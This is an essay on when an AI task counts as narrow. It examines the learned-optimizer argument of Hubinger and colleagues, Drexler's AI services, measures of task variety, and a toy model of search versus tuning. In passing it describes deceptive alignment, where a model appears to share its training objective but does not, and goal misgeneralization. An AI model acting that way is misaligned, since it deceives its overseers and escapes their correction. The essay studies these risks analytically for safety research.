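# When is an AI task narrow? Variation between instances, diversity between tasks, and learned optimizers

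## Tasks, instances and learned optimizers: the background

A narrow AI system does one kind of job, such as translating text or recognising faces, while a general one does many. Some proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, call for many narrow systems in place of one general system. One reason is that training may produce a network that runs its own search for whatever scores well on an internal objective, which may differ from the objective the developers set. The hope is that a system with a narrow enough job would have no use for such a search. Whether this hope is reasonable depends on what counts as narrow, and a job with one simple name can still include cases that have almost nothing in common.

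### Training as a search

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. To train a network, developers choose a rule for scoring its outputs, then run an algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the score. Training is therefore a search through possible settings of the weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the algorithm that does this search the base optimizer and the score it improves the base objective.

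The scores can come from several sources. In supervised learning, developers supply examples together with the right answers (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Large language models can be trained without labels because the network predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and the text already contains the right answer. Reinforcement learning needs no dataset. The network acts in an environment, receives rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state.

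In each of these set-ups, a task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The training distribution is the range of inputs that training draws on and how often each kind appears. An instance is a single input from that range, such as a sentence to translate, a board position or a maze.

Instance variation is the degree to which the instances of a single task differ from one another, while task diversity is how many different tasks there are and how different they are. Suppose a developer trains a network on one maze, with the same walls every time, and awards a point whenever the network outputs a path from start to exit. The training distribution contains a single instance, so the network can get a perfect score by storing a list of turns. If the developer instead generates a new maze for each round of training and keeps the same scoring rule, there is still one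 task, solving mazes, but a stored list no longer works because the walls change. This change increases instance variation. Training one network on mazes, sudoku and sliding-tile puzzles would instead increase task diversity. Instance variation and task diversity can change independently. A network trained on one fixed maze, one fixed sudoku and one fixed sliding-tile puzzle faces three tasks, but it can pass all of them by memorising three answers.

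### Networks that search

Training usually produces a network that does no searching. An image classifier, for example, generally turns pixels into a label without running any optimization. But a base optimizer can also produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A network that does this as a result of training is a learned optimizer. They call it a "mesa-optimizer", coined as the opposite of "meta-optimizer", because it sits one level below the base optimizer. The term means that the network as a whole runs this kind of algorithm, not that a separate agent is hidden inside it.

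Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is a learned optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, one network could solve new mazes by trying branches internally and discarding dead ends, which would make it a learned optimizer, while another might do about as well using many rules of thumb. Telling the two apart requires looking inside them. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that this would be hard, partly because researchers had limited means of interpreting networks and partly because nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer". Both difficulties affect how much one can conclude from experiments on this subject.

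The safety concern is that developers choose the base objective but not the internal objective that a learned optimizer pursues. Training keeps whatever internal objective happened to go with good scores on the training distribution, and two objectives that lead to the same behavior there can lead to different behavior elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door during training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the door, or it may still navigate competently but go to a red object instead.

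A bundle of heuristics could presumably go wrong in a similar way. What sets an optimizer apart, on their account, is that it computes its actions from its internal objective, so one should expect it to go on pursuing that objective in conditions that training never covered. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced human brains with aims of their own, including at times the aim of not having children. (They add that the comparison would not survive close scrutiny, and they don't rest the argument on it.)

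They see two separate dangers. A network might do powerful optimization that nobody asked for and take extreme actions outside its intended job. Or developers might be fine with the network optimizing, but it optimizes for the wrong thing. In the worst version of this second failure, which they call deceptive alignment, the system behaves during training as if it shared the base objective when it does not. In 2019 they were sure that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers but unsure about future ones. Work on mismatched goals has continued under the name "goal misgeneralization". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies it in purpose-built environments such as Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests.

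### AI services and task restriction

If learned optimizers are a risk, developers might try to make training less likely to produce them. One possible way to do this came from a different line of thought. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each of which performs some task for a client, which may be a person or another program. His main example is translation; others are theorem proving and aircraft design. In a 2018 talk of the same name, he described services as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost any job even though no single service could do them all.

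Hubinger and colleagues took up this idea in a two-sentence paragraph headed "Task restriction". Just before it, they had used a toy formula to argue that diverse environments favour learned optimizers, because a search at run time can adapt to the instance at hand, whereas the base optimizer has to find weights that work for every instance. They then suggested that if diversity makes learned optimizers more likely, keeping training tasks highly restricted might make them less likely. One way to do this while keeping up with other approaches might be to build many individual services that jointly offer what a general system would. They wrote only that diverse environments "seem" to raise the probability and that services "might" be a way of lowering it. The paragraph gives no way to check whether a task is restricted enough.

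Shah had already raised a related doubt about services in general. A 2019 summary by Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, sets out the case for their safety. A system that optimizes for a bounded task has little use for long-term plans, and strong training pressure towards that task should remove computation that does not serve it. Drexler also stresses that a service can be extremely good at its task without learning anything while it runs. Shah thought this missed the main worry, which is about systems that learn or plan in use, after training has finished. A service with a learned optimizer inside would be such a system. Judging whether a service is safe therefore requires asking what sort of computation training found for the task, as well as whether the task is bounded.

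### One name, many instances

The argument behind task restriction concerns the diversity of instances, but the remedy, at least on a natural reading, limits how many tasks each system has. The maze example showed that these are different quantities. A network trained on an endless supply of new mazes has one task, so it would satisfy a rule allowing only one task per system, yet the variety within that task is exactly what favours search, according to the argument. Translation is also nominally one task, but its inputs range from patents to love letters, and most are sentences the system has never met in that exact form. The outputs vary in form too. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a translation may be longer or shorter than its source and may put things in a different order.

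A single name can also cover very different tasks. In the 2018 talk, Drexler asked what it would mean to reward a single system for competence in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would "think of that as one task". Predicting the next token of text from all over the internet has one name and one scoring rule, but it covers at least the chemistry and the Greek.

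Hubinger and colleagues saw part of this problem. They acknowledge in a footnote that the number of instances is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. For example, it is unclear whether an environment that keeps the same broad features but randomises every detail has more instances than one with two plainly different categories of case and little variety within either. They hold every level fixed except one and ask how diversity changes on that level, which is good enough for a toy model. But someone deciding whether a translation service is safely narrow would need to know which level matters, and the footnote doesn't cover that.

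They also describe a case with no instance variation. Suppose a single maze is so long and complicated that listing every turn takes more space than writing down a general method for finding paths. A base optimizer with a strong enough preference for short programs might then produce a solver for all mazes after training on just that one. If that can happen in practice, reducing variation would not be a complete safeguard either.

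### Transformers and in-context learning

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues were mostly thinking about reinforcement learning, and they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Much of the discussion since then has been about transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, because transformers can adapt to their input while they run.

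The key component of a transformer is attention, which originated in translation. According to van Duijn and colleagues, earlier neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before producing any output, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. Attention let the system use the relevant parts of the source sentence for each word it produced. A transformer applies attention across an entire sequence at once, so what it computes for one token can depend on all the tokens available to it. For example, the word "bank" gets a different internal representation in a sentence about withdrawing money than in one about a swimmer by a river.

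This dependence on context can be strong enough to look like learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". The text contains no instruction and never mentions French, but a capable language model can infer the relation from the two pairs and supply the French word. In-context learning is this ability to improve at a problem from examples in the input while the model's weights stay fixed. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes it as two loops. In the outer loop, gradient training adjusts the weights over a broad distribution of tasks. In the inner loop, which happens entirely at run time, the model uses the examples in its input to adapt its internal representations.

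The outer loop may need very little variety before an inner loop appears. Lampinen and colleagues propose that any distribution of sequences in which earlier parts help predict later parts will produce some kind of in-context learning. Their simplest case is a memory task in which a model is given a list of numbers and has to reproduce it after a delay. A trained model can do this with lists that weren't in its training data. Reading ordinary prose requires something similar. To work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to use relations set up in that sentence. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, almost any task that involves sequences will lead to some adaptation at run time, and narrowing the task will not remove it.

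Adaptation is a weaker notion than optimization. The two loops look a lot like a base optimizer with a learned optimizer inside it, but the resemblance could be superficial. A model that completes the French list may be searching for the rule that best fits the examples, or it may just recognise a familiar exercise and recall the answer. Lampinen and colleagues mention cases where models answer accurately even though the example answers in the prompt are random, which suggests recall more than learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) calls the mechanisms of learning from context "still largely unknown" and offers a partial account. For the basic building block of a transformer, running with the context is mathematically equivalent to running without it on slightly altered weights. This equivalence is a reason to take the word "learning" more literally, but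 it doesn't show that a search produces the alteration. The stronger evidence for search comes from transformers trained only to fit rules to data points.

Even if a model clearly searched for the rule behind a few word pairs, it would be choosing among possible rules by how well they fit the examples, whereas the red-door agent chooses among routes by whether they end in a certain place. Both could satisfy the definition of a learned optimizer, but only the agent picks its actions for their effects on something outside itself, and the safety worry is mostly about systems like that. Whether restricting tasks would help therefore depends on which kind of variation, if any, leads training to produce learned optimizers, and on whether those optimizers fit data or act to change the world.

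## Three measures of how narrow a task is

People who call a task narrow usually mean that only certain inputs can occur, that the output has a restricted form, or that a few solutions cover every case. A task is often narrow by one of these measures and broad by another. A program that counts letters accepts any text but needs only one short procedure, while a chess program accepts only chess positions but may examine millions of continuations before it moves. If the purpose of restricting tasks is to discourage learned optimizers, a useful measure should be low when stored responses are good enough and high when a network gains from working out each case as it arrives.

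### Input domain

The input domain is the set of inputs that can occur. Developers can check and enforce it more easily than almost anything else about a task. For example, they can filter out everything but speech before it reaches a transcription system, then test the system on a sample of what gets through, without knowing what goes on inside the network. Restricting inputs can also improve safety. The red-door agent goes wrong only in mazes unlike those it trained on, so keeping the inputs in use close to the training inputs prevents many failures of that kind.

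But the domain is a poor guide to how much computation a task needs. Every sudoku is a grid of 81 cells, each blank or holding a digit from 1 to 9, yet solving a hard one often means trying a digit and backtracking when it fails. Narrowing the domain can also exclude knowledge that a task needs. Drexler considers restricting what a system can do by limiting what it knows, but general-purpose translation needs knowledge of sports, chemistry and many other subjects, so a translation system has to be limited in some way other than by subject.

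### Output format

For translation, Drexler points to the form of the job. However much a machine translation system knows, he places it among the "functions of type T :: string→ string". A function's type is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns, and a string is a sequence of characters. The job is also episodic, meaning that it ends once the system has translated one text.

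The case for this measure is that a system can affect the world only through its outputs. If a network can only name one of nine squares, it hardly matters whether the network searches internally. A person or another program can also inspect the output before anyone acts on it. Drexler sees "little to be gained" from modelling stable, episodic services as agents that optimize for future states of the world.

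But string-to-string also describes a chatbot, a theorem prover and a system that writes computer code. If other software executes the text, a string can send an email or delete a file, so how much the format restricts a system depends on what reads its output. A restricted format doesn't rule out search either, since a chess program can search through many moves and output only one. Drexler doesn't rely on the type alone, and argues that the scope of the translation task is implicit in the training data, the objective, the resource limits and the measures of efficiency. Developers never write down a formal specification of translation. This is a sensible description of engineering practice, but it gives no way to compare two training set-ups and decide which is narrower.

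### Packing many tasks into one

Someone might hope to avoid the problem by counting tasks. Unfortunately, any number of tasks can become one. Suppose a developer has k tasks. Task i has its own distribution of inputs, Dᵢ, and its own scoring rule, sᵢ(x, y), which gives the score for answering y to input x. Now define a new task as follows. Pick a number i from 1 to k with probability pᵢ, draw x from Dᵢ, and give the system the pair (i, x). Score its answer y by sᵢ(x, y). This is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs, so it meets the definition of a single task. If Sᵢ is the system's average score on task i, its average score on the new task is

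p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₖSₖ.

Because the system sees i, it never has to trade one job against another. The best answers to the separate tasks, taken together, are also the best answers to the combined one. (A small network may still have to compromise, but that is a fact about the network and not about the task.)

A developer can also split one task into many, dividing translation by language pair, then by subject, then by sentence, until each "task" is translating a single sentence. The number of tasks can therefore be anything from one to the number of possible inputs, so a rule of one task per system, taken literally, doesn't exclude any system.

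Next-token prediction does the same thing without any label. The opening lines of a chemistry paper or a Greek grammar serve as i, because the network can infer from them what sort of continuation will score well.

Reinforcement learning has a standard formalism with this structure. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. It describes one fixed problem, such as a maze whose walls never move. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a variable that selects the problem. Their contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M). C is the set of contexts, S and A are the states and actions that all contexts share, and M is a function that assigns an ordinary MDP to each context c:

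M(c) = (S, A, pᶜ, rᶜ, π₀ᶜ).

Here pᶜ, rᶜ and π₀ᶜ are the transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution for that context. The environment picks a context at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. In one of the paper's examples, the learner is a website and the context is a visitor's age, gender, location and device.

Writing the context into the state turns a contextual MDP into a single MDP. *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022) points out that for episodic problems with a visible context, the contextual version is equivalent to an ordinary episodic MDP. Hallak and colleagues object to merging contexts like this because it produces disconnected pieces, with no way to move from a state in one context to a state in another, and makes it harder to generalize. Counting these pieces gives the number of instances rather than tasks, since every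 new maze layout is a separate piece. The formalism doesn't distinguish tasks from instances. *Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says a context might encode the coordinates of a goal or the kind of robot to control. Most people would call new coordinates another instance and a new robot another task, but the formalism represents both as values of c.

The system may not see the context. In *When to ASK* (2026), the context is a "seed, ID, or parameter vector" that determines the environment. Two contexts can produce the same observation, so the agent can't always tell which one it is in. Hallak and colleagues' method for hidden contexts groups past episodes into K models. At the start of each new episode, it explores briefly, matches the episode to one of the models, and then acts on that model. The learner loses some reward in each episode before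 it identifies the context. For in-context regression, the hidden context is the weights that generate the data points, and the example pairs are evidence about them. Packing therefore requires only an input with enough evidence to identify the task, even if the input doesn't name it.

EU lawmakers have drawn the line mostly by purpose. Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets providers exempt a system in a sensitive field, such as education or migration, from the high-risk rules if it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left that exemption unchanged, and the rules for these fields begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the institute's *Article 6*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not binding, treat sorting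 school applications by grade level as narrow but not scoring or ranking them, though the inputs could be identical. Translating documents falls under a different exemption, for tasks that only prepare for an assessment, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*. The Commission would also judge a system of several components as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a provider could not escape the rules by dividing that decision among exempt services. For general-purpose models, the test is closer to counting tasks. In an example from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model that generates text and took more than 10²³ operations to train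 would normally count as general-purpose, but not if it can only transcribe speech competently. Because these tests concern a system's uses and abilities, a provider could pass them with a network that searches internally.

### Counting required solutions

The third measure is the variety of required solutions. Its main advantage is that renaming tasks does not change it, since a collection of jobs needs the same set of policies whether a developer describes it as one task or fifty. Hubinger and colleagues base their toy model on N, the number of instances in an environment, "each of which requires a completely distinct policy to succeed in".

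Hubinger and colleagues call N vague in a footnote, and the choice of level can change it enormously. Suppose a training set contains two families of maze, one with locked doors and one without. Each family has a million layouts, and each layout comes in ten wall colours. N could be two if we count families, two million if we count layouts, or twenty million if we count each colour of each layout separately. Their remedy is to hold every level fixed but one, but this doesn't give a number that we could compare across tasks.

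The difficulty is worse for chess. Hubinger and colleagues observe that chess has a very large number of board states but a single high-level strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, that works well in all of them. N for chess is one if that strategy counts as one policy, but it equals the number of board states if each state needs its own policy.

One way to fix the level is to count the distinct answers a stored table would have to hold to do the task. The table is a natural measure because it is the clearest alternative to a learned optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues note that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be an optimizer. In the maze example, wall colour no longer matters, because the same path works whatever the colour. The two families stop being a separate level, because all that matters is which paths the table needs. Tree search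 cannot be an entry in the table, because it is a procedure for producing answers.

This also settles the footnote's comparison between an environment with randomised details and one with two distinct categories. If the random details change what the system should do, the randomised environment needs more answers. If they don't, one answer may be enough for the randomised environment, and the one with two categories needs more.

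A more exact version needs a standard of performance, because many instances have several acceptable answers. The standard can be a minimum score that the system must reach on a chosen share of instances, say 99%. K is then the smallest number of stored solutions such that, for 99% of instances, at least one of them reaches the minimum score. If the K solutions are equally likely to be the right one, the variety is log₂ K bits. Eight solutions make three bits, because three yes-or-no questions can pick out one of eight. The bits measure how much information the system needs from an instance to know which solution applies.

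When some solutions are much more common than others, the number of bits is lower. If one path is right 99% of the time and another is right 1% of the time, a perfect table needs two entries, but the average uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits. (The general formula is Shannon's entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the solutions, where p is the probability of each.)

Research on contextual MDPs uses related ideas. Hallak and colleagues note that if the context is visible and takes only K values, one can learn K separate models, which amounts to using the table. They are more interested in the case where K grows with the number of episodes, as it might for a company that keeps getting new kinds of customer. *C-IDS* (2026) starts from a policy's expected total reward in each context, fixes a tolerance ε, and assumes that no two contexts are "ε-policy invariant". Contexts that were invariant could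 presumably share an entry in the table.

Measured in bits, the number of tasks turns out to matter surprisingly little. If k tasks need N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ solutions, the combined task needs at most their sum, which is at most k times the largest of them. So

log₂(N₁ + … + Nₖ) ≤ log₂ k + log₂(largest Nᵢ).

Suppose a developer splits a system that does a thousand tasks into a thousand services, one for each task. Here log₂ k is just under ten, so at least one service keeps all but ten bits of the original variety. If each task had a single fixed answer, that would be a large reduction, because ten bits would be all the variety there was. But if one of the tasks is solving new mazes or translating new sentences, ten bits may be a small part of the total. Splitting a system by task reduces variety substantially only when most of the variety is between tasks.

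### Six tasks compared

The table below rates six tasks on all three measures.

| Task | Input domain | Output format | Variety of required solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Narrow: 5,478 legal positions | Narrow: one of nine squares | About 3 bits |
| One fixed linear function | Moderate: example pairs that all follow one rule, and a new point | Narrow: one number | 0 bits |
| In-context regression | Moderate: example pairs that follow any linear rule, and a new point | Narrow: one number | About 160 bits |
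| Chess | One kind of input, but over 10⁴⁴ positions | Narrow: one move | About 11 bits |
| Translation | Wide: any text in the source language | Wide: any text in the target language | Up to about 100 bits for a 100-letter sentence |
| General assistant | Wide: any text | Wide: any text | Up to about 1,000 bits for a 1,000-letter reply |

The last column rests on debatable assumptions. For the two games, an instance is a position and a solution is a move. Nine possible squares give 3.2 bits, and the roughly 1,800 pairs of squares between which some chess piece can move give 10.8. For the regression tasks, an instance is a set of example pairs with a new point, and the table stores the weights behind the pairs, not the single number that the system outputs. The 160 bits are for 20 weights, each of which matters to a precision of one part in 256, or eight bits. The figures for text use Claude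 Shannon's old estimate that printed English carries very roughly one bit per letter. These figures are upper limits, because many sentences have several acceptable translations and many questions have several good replies.

The two regression tasks are the best argument for counting solutions. They look almost the same, since both take the same kind of input and output a single number. If the function is fixed, training can store its weights and the network can ignore the examples, but if the function is new every time, the network needs the examples to find the weights. A developer can also choose any number of functions in between. With 16 fixed weight vectors, for instance, it takes four bits to identify which one is in use. Researchers have run an experiment that varies only the number of vectors.

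Translation is not a low-variety task, and its packing bound is close to the general assistant's. A 1,000-letter translation and a 1,000-letter reply from the assistant could each need up to about 1,000 bits. Even if the assistant did a million separate jobs, none more varied than translation, its bound would be at most 20 bits higher. Similar bounds don't make the two equally dangerous, since people ask an assistant to do things they would never ask of a translator.

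The measure does badly on chess. It gives chess a lower figure than translating a short sentence, even though Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. The figure is low because a count of distinct answers leaves out how hard it is to tell which answer applies. Deciding whether a maze has a way out is an even clearer example. There are only two possible answers, or one bit, but finding the right one may require searching the whole maze.

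It can also fail in the other direction. Repeating a list of 20 digits can require any of 10²⁰ different answers, or about 66 bits, but it involves no search because the answer is in the input. Hubinger and colleagues mention a classifier trained on random noise, which is unlikely to gain anything from a compressed policy. A learned search wouldn't help there, because the correct labels follow no pattern it could use.

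Counting solutions therefore works best for comparing versions of a task that are otherwise alike, such as regression with one weight vector and regression with many. Comparing unlike tasks also requires considering how many rows the table would need and whether a short rule leads directly from each instance to its solution. A table for chess would hold only about 1,800 distinct answers, but it would need over 10⁴⁴ rows to match each position to its answer, and nobody knows a short rule that could replace those rows.

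### Difficulty relative to knowledge and experience

The count of solutions also does not account for what a system already knows, which is central to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that skill at a task reveals little on its own, because developers can increase it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing from them. In ARC, the benchmark he based on this idea, every puzzle has coloured grids as input and a coloured grid as output, but the solver has to work out a different rule for each puzzle from a few examples. The required solutions therefore vary a great deal, even though the input domain and output format barely change.

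Chollet defined the difficulty of generalizing in terms of the lengths of programs. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the desired level of skill in use, and let TrainSol be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. The difficulty is

H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol),

where H(Sol) is the length of Sol and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol with TrainSol already to hand. The result is the fraction of the solution that training leaves unsupplied. It is near zero if the best solution to the training cases already contains what the system will need, and near one if it contains almost none of it. A similar fraction describes how much of the solution the system had before training began. No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so the definition is more useful for thinking about a task than for measuring one.

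Suppose a developer trains a network on one short maze and then tests it on new ones. The shortest program for the training maze is a list of turns, which doesn't help with the new mazes, so the difficulty is close to one. If the developer trains on thousands of mazes, the shortest program is a general path-finder, and the difficulty of the same test falls to about zero. It is also about zero after training on the very long single maze that Hubinger and colleagues describe, because the shortest solution to that maze is already a path-finder. Counting solutions would give that maze zero bits, because the table would hold only one path, and would miss that training might produce a path-finder.

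But a low difficulty should not reassure someone worried about learned optimizers. The new mazes are easy in Chollet's sense because the best solution to the training cases is already a program that can search any maze.

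## Why varied instances favour solving each case at run time

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to link diverse environments to learned optimizers. In it, training has a fixed amount of optimization, which can either build good responses into the weights or build a network that searches for them at run time. The more the instances vary, the greater the advantage of search in this model. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and some of these matter a great deal.

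### The model step by step

The model measures optimization in bits, by how much the optimization narrows down a set of candidates. In training, the candidates are settings of the weights. If one in 1,024 possible settings scores at least as well as the trained network, training has supplied ten bits. Nobody can measure that fraction for a real network, so Hubinger and colleagues assume that the bits are roughly proportional to the number of training steps.

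Suppose training supplies P bits, and f(x) of them are needed to find a learned algorithm that does x bits of search on each instance at run time. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which means building good responses directly into the weights.

Suppose there are N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Tuning for one instance is then useless for the others, so each instance gets only (P − f(x))/N bits of it. Search doesn't have to be divided in this way, because the network runs it afresh on whichever instance it faces. The total for each instance is

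(P − f(x))/N + x.

In the model, training is assumed to produce the x that maximizes this total, subject to f(x) ≤ P.

Raising x by one bit adds one bit to every instance. It uses about f′(x) training bits, where f′ is the slope of f. If those bits were used for tuning instead, they would add f′(x)/N bits to each instance, so more search is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. When there are many instances, tuning adds so little to each one that search is worthwhile even if it takes many training bits.

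For example, suppose P is 1,000,000 and f(x) = x². The slope of f is 2x, so the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 1,000, where search uses up all the training bits.

| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 99,997.5 | 100,002.5 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 750 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

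Search makes almost no difference with ten instances, but it overtakes tuning at about 1,155, and by 2,000 there is no tuning left. With 10,000 instances, search supplies ten times as much optimization per instance as tuning could.

The training budget also matters. If P rises to 100 million while N stays at 1,000, the best x is still 500, but tuning rises to 99,750 bits per instance. Search falls from 40% of the total to about 0.5%. So for a fixed set of instances, more training makes search relatively less important. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' remark that when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, tuned heuristics will generally provide most of the optimization.

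They also mention in a footnote that a network has limited computation available when it runs, which further limits x. If that limit is 20 bits and there are 10,000 instances, search supplies 20 bits per instance and tuning supplies about 100. A fast, cheap AI service might therefore rely mostly on heuristics even if its task is highly varied, but with 120 bits per instance instead of 1,000, it would perform much worse than a system that could search for longer.

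### Dividing the same environment differently

The prediction depends heavily on N, which can take several values for the same environment and training, depending on what counts as an instance. For the two families of maze described earlier, with a million layouts each, N is 2 if each family counts as one instance. The best x is then 1, and each family gets almost 500,000 bits of tuning. If each layout counts as an instance, N is two million, the best x is 1,000, and there is no tuning.

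One could even argue that N is 1, because a single path-finding policy solves every maze. The model then predicts half a bit of search, even though that policy is itself a search. Counting the distinct answers that a stored table would need avoids this problem, and here it supports using the larger number as long as most layouts need different paths. But P and f are also unknown for real systems. At best, the model gives a reason to expect more search as N grows, but developers can't use it to work out how narrow a task has to be.

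### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument for search that doesn't depend on N. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a short way to specify complicated behaviour. This is the reasoning behind their example of the single, very long maze.

Suppose the correct route passes 100,000 junctions, each with two ways to go, so that storing it takes 100,000 bits. A path-finding program that explores corridors, records where it has been and backs out of dead ends might take a few thousand bits, however long the maze is. A training method strongly biased towards short programs would produce the path-finder, whereas the toy model with N = 1 predicts practically no search. The saving depends on the network receiving the maze as input, since otherwise the program would also have to store a map. More variety strengthens the argument, because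 the same path-finder could solve a thousand such mazes without storing a route for each.

It is unclear how strongly gradient descent prefers short programs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest several possible sources of such a preference. Developers may penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights, networks tend to fit simple functions even without these measures, and a small network has to fit its policy into few weights. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, replies that modern training does not strongly favour short descriptions and that networks run on a fixed amount of computation. Search takes up computation and memory that the network could otherwise use for a better direct policy. In the long maze, a path-finder may have to explore thousands of dead ends, while a network that has stored the route just outputs the next turn. If weights are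 plentiful and computation at run time is scarce, storing the route could easily be the better option.

Hubinger and colleagues agree with the post that penalising length favours learned optimizers while penalising running time works against them. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. They disagree with the post mainly about which pressure is likely to be stronger in practice, and the post says that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings. Either way, a system that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, which makes search more feasible. Today's language models get some of this extra time by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

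### When instances share a solution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of their paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), and other researchers questioned its assumptions in the comments. One commenter compared the toy model with pre-training, in which developers train a network on broad data so that it can later adapt quickly to specific jobs. Pre-training becomes more worthwhile as the number of jobs grows, but in the toy model training becomes less useful relative to search as N grows. The commenter suggested that the model fails here because the jobs don't need completely distinct policies. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, did well on many of them with a single policy of predicting text.

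To add this effect to the model, suppose 600,000 of the million training bits can go into features that help with every instance, such as grammar for text. These bits count in full for each instance, just as search does, but each bit of optimization they provide takes far fewer training bits than a bit of search. With 10,000 instances, the remaining 400,000 training bits would then go to search and produce about 632 bits of it per instance. That is still a substantial search, but only about 0.1% of the optimization each instance receives.

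However, instances that have something in common can still favour search. A million mazes are alike mainly in that the same path-finding method solves them all, so the shared part of the solution may itself be a search.

### The cost of a search algorithm

The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, meaning that an algorithm that does x bits of search is no harder to find for a varied environment than for a uniform one. Hubinger and colleagues defended this assumption in a footnote, arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever one applies it.

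In the comments, Rohin Shah, who had earlier doubted the safety case for AI services, called this "blatantly false" unless only "things like AIXI" count as optimizers. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, and no real computer could run it. Real optimizers, including people, have knowledge of their domain built in. Without it, they would have to repeat work that evolution or training had already done.

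Shah's examples came from computer science. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and no known method solves it quickly in general. But there is a fast method if the formula consists of conditions with only two terms each. Finding the longest path through a network of points is also hard in general, but easy if the links have directions and never form a loop. *Structure vs. Combinatorics in Computational Complexity* (2013) similarly argues that an unstructured problem gives an algorithm little to exploit, so if the problem is hard, no algorithm can do much better than trying every possibility. A good search is therefore often specific to the structure of its problem, and training has to find that structure.

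Evan Hubinger replied that the difficulty of getting optimization would certainly vary, but suspected that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need. Hubinger agreed that the footnote was too strong, and it now says only that the difficulty should be "relatively independent" of the environment. Shah "quite strongly" had the opposite intuition about how environments differ, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

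Suppose finding the algorithm takes g × x² training bits, where g increases with N. How much this matters depends on how fast g grows. The best x is N/(2g), within the budget. If g = √N, then 10,000 instances lead to 50 bits of search instead of 1,000. If g = N, the best x is half a bit however many instances there are, so variety gives no reason to expect more search. The argument works only if g grows more slowly than N.

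This seems quite likely when the instances all belong to one well-defined task. A path-finder that works on a thousand mazes probably needs little or no change to work on a million. It is less likely when a developer adds new tasks, because searching for a chess move and searching for a way to synthesise a chemical require very different knowledge. If so, the toy model is a better argument about instance variation than about task diversity. That is a problem for the proposal to build one service per task, because the proposal mainly reduces task diversity.

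Shah also objected that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options, predict their results and evaluate those results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, could simulate future moves using the games' exact rules. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota and DeepMind's for StarCraft had no such simulator and did not use AlphaZero's approach. Most of their optimization seemed to happen during training, unless they had learned to search in ways that nobody could see.

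### Heuristics as an alternative to search

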